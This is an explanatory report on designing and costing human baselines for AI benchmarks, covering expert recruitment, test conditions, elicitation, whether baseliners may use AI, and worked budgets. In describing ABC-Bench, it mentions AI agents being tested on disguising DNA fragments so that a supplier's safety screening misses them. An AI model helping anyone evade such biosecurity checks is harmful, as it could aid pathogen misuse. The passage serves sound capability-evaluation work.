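The Virology Capabilities Test matched people to questions more closely. Its questions, which often include an image, are about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment or what to do next. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, helped create the test because advice on laboratory problems can help people develop vaccines but also misuse viruses. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions, of which 322 were kept after review. The reviewers removed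 any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist only questions about methods in which they had declared expertise. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that the virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test. These two figures are not directly comparable because the virologists and o3 answered different sets of questions. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had been given, and o3 did better than 94% of the virologists.

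The virologists' score of 22.1% does not mean that they fail at four-fifths of their laboratory work, because the questions were written by virologists about problems they thought people would struggle to solve without an experienced adviser. The answer key was also the agreed view of a few virologists, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying what their colleagues would agree on. In a few cases, AI models consistently gave answers that differed from the key, and SecureBio began to question whether expert opinion was still a reliable standard. A virologist who consulted colleagues, as most do, might score well above 22.1%.

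Models have continued to improve on the test. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the Beam model scored 52%, tying for third place among 13 models. The report gives the experts' score as 21.1% instead of 22.1%. For SecureBio's newer test on human pathogens, it compares Beam's 61% with a human reference of 31%. That reference is a score that SecureBio says exceeds the median expert's, not an average.

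### Checking expertise

Evaluators usually look at degrees first, because they are easy to verify. But a doctorate in biology may be twenty years old or cover only one family of proteins. A CV shows what someone has worked on recently, but the evaluator needs to know the field to judge whether that work is relevant to a particular question. Asking people to name their own specialisms, as SecureBio did, gives a closer match, but some people may overestimate their expertise.

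A screening task, such as Nangia and Bowman's practice questions for crowdworkers, tests ability directly. But the more the task resembles the test, the more the baseline describes people who are good at that test, so evaluators should report how many candidates they turned away. Where evaluators recruit can matter too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to disclose anything about recruitment that is likely to bias the sample, such as taking every expert from one research group.

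*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) attempted close matching and shows how difficult it is. It asked people and AI models to predict the results of 405 experiments in 33 branches of physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, so that the models would not have seen the results in training. A separate group of experts, about three-quarters of them with doctorates, provided the human baseline. Sehwag and colleagues say they matched the branches to individual specialisms so that people answered questions in their area of active research.

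The details suggest a looser match between experts and questions. The percentages given for the experts' degrees and fields correspond to 39 people. Seven of them were physicists, who had nine branches of physics to cover. A table of who answered what lists zoology among the backgrounds for quantum physics and optics, and "digital technologies applied to education" for seven of the ten branches of chemistry. The table may omit some people's second specialisms, but a reader can't assume that a particle physicist answered every question on particle physics.

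The experts averaged about 20%, and the models ranged from 14% to 26%. Experts scored 8.8% in chemistry, 23% in biology and 26% in physics. Poor matching could explain the low chemistry score, but the models also tended to do worst in chemistry, so those questions may have been harder. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, and newer models may score higher.

The experts were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. Sehwag and colleagues asked both to rate how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts got about 5% right when they thought prediction was impossible and about 80% right when they thought it was very feasible. The models got about 20% right whatever rating they gave. A laboratory that let its advisers decline to answer would therefore have found the experts far more useful, even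 though the best models had higher average accuracy.

Expertise in a subject is also different from knowledge of a project. A first-rate specialist who is new to a project (a "low-context" worker) may still need days to learn how the laboratory or company does things.

### Teams and pooled answers

The research group Epoch AI used teams to make a human baseline for FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, because no mathematician knows every branch of mathematics. It held a contest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025, according to its *FrontierMath competition*. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about forty people took part in eight teams of four or five. Entrants had to show exceptional ability, for example with a doctorate or a very strong record in undergraduate competitions. They had 4.5 hours for 23 questions and could use the internet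 and write code, but not use generative AI.

Epoch AI compared the teams with o4-mini-medium, then the best AI model on the test. The result depended on how it counted the human answers:

| Way of counting | People | o4-mini-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Average team, contest questions | 19% | 22% |
| Solved by at least one of the eight teams, contest questions | 35% | 22% |
| Average team, adjusted to the full test's mix of difficulty | About 30% | About 37% |
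| Solved by at least one team, adjusted in the same way | 52% | About 37% |

The average is probably too low to represent a well-chosen team. Sixteen of the questions came from four specialised areas, and none of the eight teams had an expert in all four. Most participants came from the Boston area, which has few specialists in mathematical analysis, and undergraduates made up about half of most teams.

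Pooling the answers fills those gaps, but it also gives people eight tries at each question against the model's one. A fairer comparison would give the model eight tries as well. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 solved 29% of problems on one try and 43% when a correct answer on any of eight tries counted. That gain of 14 percentage points is close to the 16 that pooling added for the human teams, though the two sets of questions were different.

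Epoch AI estimated the human score on the contest questions at 20% to 30%, and its best guess for the full test was 30% to 50%. The second range is less certain because it rests on an adjustment for the contest's high share of research-level problems, which made up 70% of the contest but 40% of the full test. The same adjustment gives o4-mini-medium 37% on the full test, but it scored 19%. One possible reason is that the contest's easier problems were unusually easy for their level, which would make the adjusted human score too high as well.

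Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, so the human and AI scores from 2025 come from a set with many errors. The contest is also now of little use for judging the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, whose problems are harder than any in the contest.

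### Average, top tenth and best ever

A company that wants to compare a model with a typical new employee needs the average score of qualified people. If it can choose carefully among applicants, it should use the top tenth instead. A safety evaluator may also need the top tenth, because the worry is a model that gives people better help than they could get from nearly any specialist. The 2025 virology results show that a model can beat the average without reaching the top tenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, about one and a half times the average virologist's score, but a quarter of the virologists did better on their own questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed 81% of them. Of the three models, only o3, which outperformed 94%, reached the top tenth.

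Small studies cannot support such fine distinctions. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, had nine human participants, so its top tenth is less than one person. The best score also tends to rise with the number of participants, so "better than the best human tested" is a stronger claim when 500 people were tested than when ten were.

The best human result may combine the performances of several people. Besides its median, *ARC-AGI-3* records the fewest moves anyone needed on each level at the first try, then adds up these minimums across different players. Perhaps no single player could have achieved that total. The pooled FrontierMath score has the same limitation.

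To show that AI has gone beyond the best human performance so far, evaluators can use problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. They gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved only two problems (3%), but this still exceeded the human score, which was zero by definition. However, mathematicians may have spent much more time on some of the problems than on others, so solving one does not always show that a model has outdone a serious human effort.

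## Giving people and AI systems fair conditions

A person taking a test reads a screen, remembers part of it and types an answer. A language model receives the same test as text, or as an image turned into numbers, and returns text. Evaluators can't give people and models identical conditions, so they have to decide which differences matter for the claim they want to make.

A person and a vision system do not get quite the same input from the same photograph. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that people see sharply and in full colour only at the centre of their gaze, whereas a vision system may get every part of the image at equal resolution. Many vision systems also have to choose their answers from a fixed list of labels, while people can usually describe what they see more freely.

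People and machines can also be scored differently. In one early test of visual reasoning, people passed a task by making seven correct decisions in a row, while machines were scored on accuracy. *Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations* (2019) explains why the percentage of people who passed can't be compared directly with a machine's accuracy. An earlier conversion assumed that everyone who passed would classify every image correctly and that everyone else would guess, which turns a pass rate of 80% into an accuracy of 90%. The 2019 paper instead estimates how often a machine would pass the human version, which gives a result less favourable to people.

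### Performance and competence

Firestone, a psychologist, borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. Psychologists therefore used puppet shows, which infants only had to watch. The infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, apparently because they had expected the objects to fall.

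A fairer test doesn't always remove a difference in performance. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* describes how vision researchers limit people by showing a picture briefly and then covering it with a pattern, which leaves the brain less opportunity to reprocess the image. For language models, evaluators can change how they read a model's answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't reply in the format a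 test requires but shows the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to different endings of a sentence.

The distinction between performance and competence applies to success as well as failure. A student may do well on a test by cheating, or do badly despite knowing the material because they panic. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), which uses these examples, observes that researchers studying language models had almost always used the distinction to discount good results and rarely to excuse bad ones.

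A human baseline measures how people perform under particular conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people on an earlier set of ARC puzzles, describes its average as what paid workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk typically achieve at a given rate of pay. Different pay, more time pressure or a broader sample might have changed that average. It can be used to predict how such workers will do under such conditions, but citing it as proof that people are incapable of something would be a serious mistake.

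### A framework for the human side

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) turns these ideas into three principles for study design. Evaluators should allow for differences between human and machine cognition, match the trials given to people and AI systems, and follow good practice from psychology. Good practice includes pilot studies, attention checks, trials in random order, ethical review and fair pay. It also means not using members of the research team as participants, a rule that METR broke when it had one of its researchers time himself on the MATH questions.

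Cowley and colleagues give the example of a test of one-shot learning, the ability to recognise a new kind of object after seeing it once. People have seen so many real objects that a photograph of a dog or a chair would not test this, so they generated nonsense objects by computer and labelled the categories with letters. Participants saw five examples from each of five categories and one example from a sixth, then sorted further objects. Because an algorithm can store images perfectly and people can't, participants also got blurred reminders of the categories. The analysis covered 134 people from Mechanical Turk.

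| Examples seen of the category | Difficulty | People | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Easy | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Five | Hard | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| One | Easy | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| One | Hard | 70.4% | 36.7% |

People did about as well after one example as after five, while the algorithm did far worse after one. A single overall score would have hidden this difference, along with the algorithm's lead on hard objects it had seen five times. The blurred pictures shown as reminders may have helped people too much, since participants could have matched the new object against them instead of learning the category. Cowley and colleagues told participants not to do this but could not be sure they complied.

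### How each setting changes the result

Vague instructions lower people's scores because some of them misunderstand the task, and practice items partly offset this. The models in Nangia and Bowman's study had far more practice than the crowdworkers, but in experiments borrowed from psychology, people often have the advantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that they may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while the model gets only the question. Extra demands that have little to do with the ability being tested can also hide what a model can do, according to research cited in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. The easiest remedy is to put the instructions and worked examples that people see into the model's prompt.

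Tools and internet access usually raise human scores, as Microsoft's two comparisons with physicians suggest. But tools only help people who know how to use them. Giving a biologist the same command line as an AI agent may slow the biologist down, even though the conditions look equal.

A short time limit lowers the scores of people who are able but slow. Evaluators can also limit an AI system by capping how much text it produces or how many steps it takes, but there is no agreed way to convert these limits into hours of human work. It therefore helps to report how many people were still working when time ran out, because if most were, the score reflects speed as much as ability.

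Extra tries raise scores by an amount that depends on why the first try failed. If a test-taker has the same chance p of solving every problem, and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

GPT-5 solved 29% of FrontierMath problems on one try, so by this formula it should have solved about 94% in eight tries. It solved only 43%, because it failed many of the same problems every time. The extra tries still increased its score by about half.

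Unlike AI systems, people also get tired. Cowley and colleagues limited the number of trials and mixed easy ones with hard ones so that participants would not get discouraged. They also suggest leaving out trials that would frustrate people too much, though this can remove the items on which people and AI differ most. Where the work is tiring, such as watching a security camera all night, the baseline should include fatigue.

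Pay affects what people prioritize and can affect how soon they give up. A fixed sum per item rewards speed, and a bonus for each correct answer rewards accuracy, unless people can earn more by skipping hard items, as they could in the ARC-AGI-2 study. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so Cowley and colleagues ran a pilot to find out how many tasks people could finish in an hour, then set a rate per task that came to roughly $15 an hour.

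### Prepared systems and unprepared people

Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance out of a test-taker. AI systems usually get much more of it than people do. A developer can run a test many times, rewrite the instructions, add tools and change how the system manages its memory. For example, OpenAI's own memory tools greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A person taking the test to set a human baseline often sees it only once and gets no feedback.

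People bring years of education and experience to a test, which is why Cowley and colleagues invented objects. But experience in accountancy only partly prepares an accountant for an unfamiliar answer format with strict marking.

Whether the imbalance matters depends on the claim. A safety evaluator wants to know what a model could do for someone who works hard to get the most out of it, so heavy elicitation is right. If the evaluator then says the model "exceeds experts", the experts need a comparable chance to show what they can do. Giving them practice tasks, feedback on an early attempt and a choice of tools would take much less effort than developers already put into the AI system.

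### ABC-Bench from recruitment to results

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a human baseline in enough detail to show how these settings combine. SecureBio, which also helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, built the benchmark to measure whether AI agents can do practical molecular biology that could be misused. The agents design DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, disguise fragments so that a DNA supplier's safety checks miss them, and write code for a liquid-handling robot.

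The baseliners had a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of Python programming, and SecureBio checked their CVs. They had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for each one they finished, or $40 an hour if they used the full time. Payment required "reasonable effort" but did not depend on the score, so they had a reason to finish but little reason to keep checking their work.

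SecureBio told the baseliners not to use AI and checked in two ways. It used the screenshot feature of Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, and it compared submissions by hand with answers that AI models had produced. Neither check is watertight. A screenshot can't show a phone lying beside the keyboard, and a comparison catches copied code more easily than a borrowed idea. A supervised room would be safer, but few specialists will travel to one for a day. In this case, undetected AI help would probably have raised the human scores, so it can't explain why they were so low:

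| Task | Baseliners | Average human score | Average scores of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing fragments | 12 | 33% | 70% to 100% |
| Evading safety checks | 13 | 22% | 39% to 78% |
| Programming the robot | 9 | 20% | 51% to 100% |

The AI figures are averages over ten runs and leave out refusals. On the second task, three of the eight models refused every time and a fourth refused more than 90% of the time.

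On the first task, the human average is a poor summary of individual scores. Liu and colleagues report that average and each model's percentile among the baseliners, which together imply that one person scored 100%, four scored about 75% and the other seven scored zero or very close to it. A model could therefore beat the median expert by getting almost anything right. Three models with averages of 70% to 75% did better than only seven of the 12 people.

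More than half of a group of qualified biologists scored about zero on a task based on a standard laboratory technique. The test conditions are a likely cause, as Liu and colleagues also suspect. They had set every task as a coding problem, which suits AI agents, but a biologist would more naturally design fragments by hand or with a dedicated web tool. Several submissions contained coding errors despite the Python requirement, even though SecureBio corrected simple mistakes such as wrong indentation before marking. Baseliners spent 175 hours in total, or about five hours per submission, so many may also have run out of time. Liu and colleagues think that feedback on the first task would have led some people to spend less time on research and more on checking.

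Separate laboratory experiments show how much feedback can help an AI model. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote code for a real robot, and a human assistant passed back any error messages until the code ran. The model corrected each error in one revision, and all three experiments assembled the DNA correctly, a higher success rate than in simulation. The model did not have this help in the benchmark, where it could use the simulator but did not always check its work thoroughly.

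ABC-Bench is good evidence that AI agents outperform most biologists of this kind at the coded version of these tasks, but much weaker evidence that biologists working in their usual way would do worse than the agents. For future baselines, Liu and colleagues recommend letting people use their normal tools, even if these differ from the agents' tools.

### Whether baseliners may use AI

Many professionals now use AI as a normal part of their work. The main argument for banning it is that the baseline would otherwise no longer compare people with AI. A baseliner who pastes the question into the model under test will produce that model's answer. A baseline made without AI also lasts longer, because one made with AI depends partly on which model people used and is out of date when a better model appears.

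A manager deciding whether to hand work to an AI system needs to compare it with employees using their usual tools, which include a search engine, a spreadsheet and probably an AI assistant. A baseline that removes these tools doesn't measure how well those employees do the work. Safety evaluators face a similar problem when they use human baselines, as Liu and colleagues want, to show how much a new model adds to what people can already do. People can already use last year's models, so comparing the new model only with unaided experts will tend to exaggerate what it adds.

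Unaided baseliners are also becoming hard to recruit, as METR found when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that began in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

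Many developers did not want to risk being barred from using AI. More declined to take part than before, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem, but it thinks the main cause was that developers expected more from AI (METR, 2026). Some participants also ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they could no longer say how long either had taken.

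METR's first study, from early 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the second study, developers who returned from the first took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval (a range of plausible values) from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the study were those that stood to gain most. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and says the data suggest a material speed-up. Both intervals include no effect, so that conclusion depends heavily on METR's reasoning about what was missing.

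A human baseline that bans AI faces the same selection problem. The people who agree to work without AI for a day may be those who use it least and have stayed in practice, so their scores may overstate what their colleagues could do unaided. Evaluators can reduce the problem by paying more, keeping sessions short and setting the tasks themselves, and they can at least record how many people refused because of the ban.

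METR has since tried a design in which everybody uses AI. In its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, all participants worked on speeding up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

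This design removes the main reason for refusing to take part, and a fixed task prevents people from holding back the work that suits AI best. But without an unaided group, the 1.8 ratio measures the advantage of one model over another, not the advantage of having AI. It also comes from a pilot with a single task and could differ at another level of performance. METR could track progress by repeating the exercise with each new model, without asking anyone to give up AI, but it would still need at least one unaided group to connect the results to human ability.

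### Testing people and AI together

Kulveit and colleagues propose mainly testing people and AI working together. They suggest measuring the team's performance, the effects on the person (such as whether they learn or trust the AI too much) and how smoothly the two work together. Scores for people and AI working separately are a poor guide to any of this. In one study they cite, people and AI together judged systematic reviews of research more accurately than either did alone. In another, using a language model as a sounding board helped non-experts produce work closer to experts' quality, but having it write the first draft made the experts' work worse.

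Every test of a team needs people, which makes testing expensive. To limit the cost, Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of testing. Developers would screen every model on its own, use cheap substitutes for human partners while improving a design, and bring in real participants only when a system is close to deployment or a new field needs its first baseline. The substitutes could be AI models trained to imitate users, though Kulveit and colleagues accept that current ones probably understate how tired, biased and varied real people are. They also expect shared platforms to lower the cost, and point to LMArena, a public ranking of models built on crowdsourced votes, and to companies that recruit patients for clinical trials.

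That answer is more convincing for everyday tasks than for specialist ones. Many people can vote on which of two chatbot answers they prefer, but a platform can't increase the number of virologists. Evaluators also need scores for the people alone and the AI alone to show that a partnership adds anything, so a team test adds to the cost of an ordinary baseline. The AI's own score also has to leave room for improvement, and the models' scores in Mercor's accounting study did not.

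## Estimating what a baseline will cost

By the time evaluators have chosen the tasks, the people and the conditions, they have settled most of the cost of a human baseline. A rough budget is:

cost = tasks × (successful attempts wanted ÷ success rate) × hours per attempt × hourly pay + recruitment + task repair + supervision + scoring + computing

The first term is pay for attempts. It rises in proportion to task length, whereas some of the other costs hardly depend on length. Pay for attempts is therefore a fairly small part of the total cost for half-hour tasks and most of it for week-long tasks.

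### Paying for attempts

To measure how long a task takes, evaluators need people who finish it, but they also have to pay those who fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that people made 558 attempts at METR's longer tasks and succeeded in 286 (51%). At that rate, three successes take about six attempts. An appendix gives a total of about 460 attempts, which would mean about five attempts for three successes.

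A budget should use the success rate for tasks of the planned length. On METR's shortest tasks, which take seconds, 95% of attempts succeeded, but on its longest the rate was often below 50%. Using an average rate also underestimates the number of attempts needed when some tasks are harder than others. If people succeed 80% of the time on half the tasks and 20% of the time on the other half, the average is 50%, which implies six attempts per task to get three successes. But three successes take about four attempts on an easy task and 15 on a hard one, so the evaluator needs an average of more than nine attempts per task.

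Some tests give every attempt a usable score, so the cost formula doesn't include a success rate. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how well people and AI models design machine-learning experiments. They paid 24 researchers to work on eight tasks and used the best human result on each task as the baseline.

Evaluators have to estimate the hours per attempt before they can measure them, and their estimates can be too high or too low. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), Mercor's test of work in consulting, banking and law, experts expected a sample of tasks to take 1.70 hours on average, but the people who then did them took 1.37. For *AlphaEval* (2026), specialists corrected an AI system's time estimates for 94 work tasks. They cut the hours for software engineering from 2,458 to 946 but raised those for healthcare from 86 to 132. A few pilot attempts at tasks of each length would reveal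 errors of this size cheaply.

Old timings can also be too low. According to *Cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, people now need 20 hours for a METR task that took eight in 2024, because engineers have got used to working with AI. If that is typical, a budget based on the 2024 timings would cover less than half the cost.

Hourly pay depends on who the people are and where they work. Members of the public cost about $12 to $15 an hour on Prolific, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). ARC Prize paid members of the public at least $77 an hour to attend a test session in person, which is not far below the basic $100 an hour that METR offered skilled programmers in a recruitment notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*. METR also offered bonuses based on the average time people took on a task. Everyone who succeeded would get another $50 for each hour of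 that average, and the fastest would get a further $100 per hour. With six attempts of equal length and three successes, these bonuses add about 42% to the basic pay.

### The other costs

Recruitment costs include paying people who turn out to be unsuitable. METR paid candidates to do a trial task of 15 minutes to eight hours, or $25 to $800 per candidate at the basic rate. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid each of their researchers to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting.

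The cost of repairing tasks is easy to underestimate, because many faults come to light only when people try the tasks. In *APEX-Agents*, Mercor found minor problems in 10% of the 96 tasks that people attempted. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, about a third of the set in total. When a definition changes, the earlier human attempts may no longer count. Evaluators who keep only tasks that people can solve also pay to test the ones they discard. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games for ARC-AGI-3 and kept 135.

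Supervision covers scheduling, answering questions and checking for cheating. METR recorded its baseliners' screens and voices so that staff could review the attempts.

Scoring costs almost nothing if a computer can do it, but expert marking can cost more than the attempt itself. *PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI can reproduce research papers, allows 12 hours of expert time to mark each reproduction, or $1,200 at $100 an hour. Markers who charge more per hour may still cost less per mark if they work faster. When METR had people mark changes to its own code, programmers who maintained that code took 3.5 minutes on average, while contractors took eight. The maintainers' marks also agreed with each other much more closely than the contractors' did.

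Computing is usually a small part of a baseline's cost. Each researcher in Jaffe and Sherburn's study had one graphics processor for up to 40 hours at $2.50 an hour, so processor time made up at most $100 of the average $9,123 cost per attempt. But if the task were to train a large AI model, it might need a thousand processors, which would cost $100,000 for 40 hours, many times the researcher's pay.

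### A worked budget

Suppose an evaluator wants three successes on each task, expects half of all attempts to succeed and pays $100 an hour. Each task would then need about six attempts, which would cost $300 for a 30-minute task and $24,000 for a 40-hour task. Thirty 40-hour tasks would cost $720,000.

The table adds the other costs for thirty tasks of three different lengths. It assumes that:

- each recruit costs $800, because candidates do a four-hour paid trial and half of them pass
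- each recruit works for up to 80 hours, and each task needs six different people
- ten of the thirty tasks need ten hours of repair each, and people have to repeat all the attempts at three tasks
- supervision takes 15 minutes per attempt plus 5% of the time worked, and scoring takes eight minutes per attempt
- staff also cost $100 an hour, and each attempt uses one processor at $2.50 an hour.

| Cost | 30-minute tasks | 4-hour tasks | 40-hour tasks |
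|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for attempts | $9,000 | $72,000 | $720,000 |
| Recruitment | $4,800 | $7,200 | $72,000 |
| Task repair | $10,900 | $17,200 | $82,000 |
| Supervision | $5,000 | $8,100 | $40,500 |
| Scoring | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Computing | $200 | $1,800 | $18,000 |
| Total | $32,300 | $108,700 | $934,900 |

Repair is the largest cost for the 30-minute tasks. Pay for attempts makes up two-thirds of the total for the 4-hour tasks and more than three-quarters for the 40-hour ones. Recruitment costs also rise steeply for the 40-hour tasks, because 7,200 hours of work at 80 hours per person requires 90 people.

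The estimates in the 40-hour column may be too high, because people who fail often give up early. On ARC-AGI-3's games, the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one 8.1. If failed attempts at the 40-hour tasks were shorter by the same proportion, pay for attempts would fall from $720,000 to about $622,000. But the $720,000 would rise to $1.02 million with METR's bonuses, or double if the success rate were 25% instead of 50%.

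The budget also leaves out the cost of making the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that they spent 30 hours designing and building each task. *AgentSynth* (2025) reports that the 175 tasks in another benchmark, TheAgentCompany, took 3,000 hours to make, or about 17 hours each. At 30 hours per task and $100 an hour, making thirty tasks would cost $90,000. That is nearly three times the cost of the baseline for 30-minute tasks, but a tenth of the cost of the baseline for 40-hour tasks.

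METR's experience in 2025 fits the shorter end of this range. In *47*, a podcast interview with Filan, METR researcher David Rein said that creating or finding tasks was still more expensive and difficult than paying people to attempt them. He expected the balance to shift as tasks grew to take weeks or months.

### What published studies paid

Few studies publish both their pay and their hours, so most of the totals below come from multiplying published rates by published counts. *SUPER* (2024), however, which tests whether AI agents can set up and run research code, gives the full cost of hiring Upwork freelancers to write reference solutions.

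| Study | People | Pay | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (planned) | Public, online | $12–15 an hour | 750 one-hour sessions | $9,000–11,250 |
| Chollet and colleagues (ARC-AGI-2) | Public, in person | $115–150 per 90-minute session, plus $5 per task solved | 515 sessions | $59,000–119,000 |
| *ARC-AGI-3* | Public, in person | $115–140 per 90-minute session, plus $5 per game solved | 486 people, 428 hours of play | At least $56,000 |
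| *SUPER* | Freelance programmers | $30–40 an hour | 50 solutions | $6,580 |
| Liu and colleagues (ABC-Bench) | Biologists | $200 per finished task | Up to five hours per task | — |
| Kwa and colleagues (HCAST, RE-Bench and shorter tasks) | Software, machine-learning and security professionals | $100 an hour plus bonuses, as advertised | 807 attempts, 2,529 hours | About $253,000 before bonuses |
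| Jaffe and Sherburn | Machine-learning researchers | $119 an hour | 24 attempts | About $219,000, including computing |

The METR total is the least certain. According to its notice, METR had recently raised its pay, so some baseliners may have earned less than $100 an hour, and METR's own staff did the shortest tasks. But the total is consistent with Rein's recollection that the baselines for HCAST, METR's main set of software tasks, cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly a few hundred thousand.

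The ARC-AGI-3 total is based on one paid session per participant. If that is right, ARC Prize would have paid for 729 hours, and it recorded 428 hours of play. The rest presumably went on arrival, instructions, breaks and excluded attempts. A budget for in-person testing should therefore cover all the hours people are present, which may be many more than the hours they spend on the tasks.

Human attempts can also cost far more than AI attempts. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost an average of $282 per attempt, about a thirtieth of what a human attempt cost.

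### How costs grow as AI improves

Evaluators learn most from tasks near the limit of what AI can do, and those tasks get longer as models improve. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the two. Over a year it multiplies task length by:

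2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

The hours per attempt therefore rise about tenfold a year. If nothing else changes, an evaluator who pays $24,000 for a baseline on one 40-hour task will, a year later, pay $240,000 for one task at the new limit and $7.2 million for thirty such tasks. METR's two measured rates would give yearly increases of about sevenfold and seventeenfold. The actual increase in cost could be larger, because people tend to succeed less often on longer tasks.

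METR has not kept up with this growth. In January 2026 its set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Newsroom America reported that the November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. The measurements are probably missing both because of cost and because people with the right skills have to be available for days or weeks at a time.

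### Shortages and delays

Someone who has attempted a task already knows it, so a second try would not measure the same thing. Six attempts at one task therefore require six qualified people. They are easy to find for ordinary programming, but a narrow branch of science may have only a few dozen specialists, some of whom will have helped to write the test. Higher pay may persuade more of them to take part, but training new ones takes a long time.

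Long attempts exclude many people who have the right skills. A 40-hour task takes a week of full-time work, and a 400-hour task takes ten weeks. Someone with a senior job can rarely take that much leave, whatever the pay. A contractor who works ten hours a week would need four weeks for the shorter task and 40 weeks for the longer one. In its notice, METR asked people for only 16 hours in total and let them choose when to work.

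People may also accept dull work and then stop trying. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some of METR's baseliners gave up because they were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme made this worse, since people who were stuck could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving to another task. A higher hourly rate doesn't remove that incentive if the next task pays the same rate and offers a better chance of a bonus. Evaluators could instead pay a fixed amount for serious effort, but then they would have to judge what counts as serious.

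Human studies also take longer to organise. METR can in theory complete about 1,000 AI runs in a day, although the whole process takes one to two weeks. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize held three rounds of human testing, two to three months apart. It later switched to smaller sessions three times a week so that designers could fix faulty games sooner. Kulveit and colleagues also list ethics approval as a source of delay. Approval may cost little, but university researchers usually need it before they can recruit anyone, and they may have to apply again if they change the tasks or the payments. An evaluator who receives a model only a few weeks before its release therefore needs to have the baseline ready before the model arrives.

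### Ways to spend less

The simplest way to reduce the cost is to have people attempt only a sample of the tasks. Mercor did this with *APEX-Agents*, giving 96 of about 480 tasks to experts who had not written or reviewed them. At 1.37 hours each, this took about 130 hours, whereas one attempt at every task would have taken about 660. Mercor applied the resulting corrections to the rest of the set, but an error found only in one untested task would remain. The untested tasks also have only estimated times.

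A sample of tasks represents the whole set only if evaluators choose it at random, preferably within each range of task lengths. Skipping the expensive tasks saves the most money, but evaluators then learn nothing about the tasks for which estimates are least reliable. METR's measured times have this weakness because few of them are for tasks of eight hours or more.

Evaluators can also limit the time spent on each task. *SUPER* gave its freelancers four hours per task, with up to two more in some cases. A time limit turns slow successes into failures, so the people who succeed look faster than people in general. Evaluators could instead collect two successes per task rather than three, which saves a third of the pay but makes the average time about 22% less precise.

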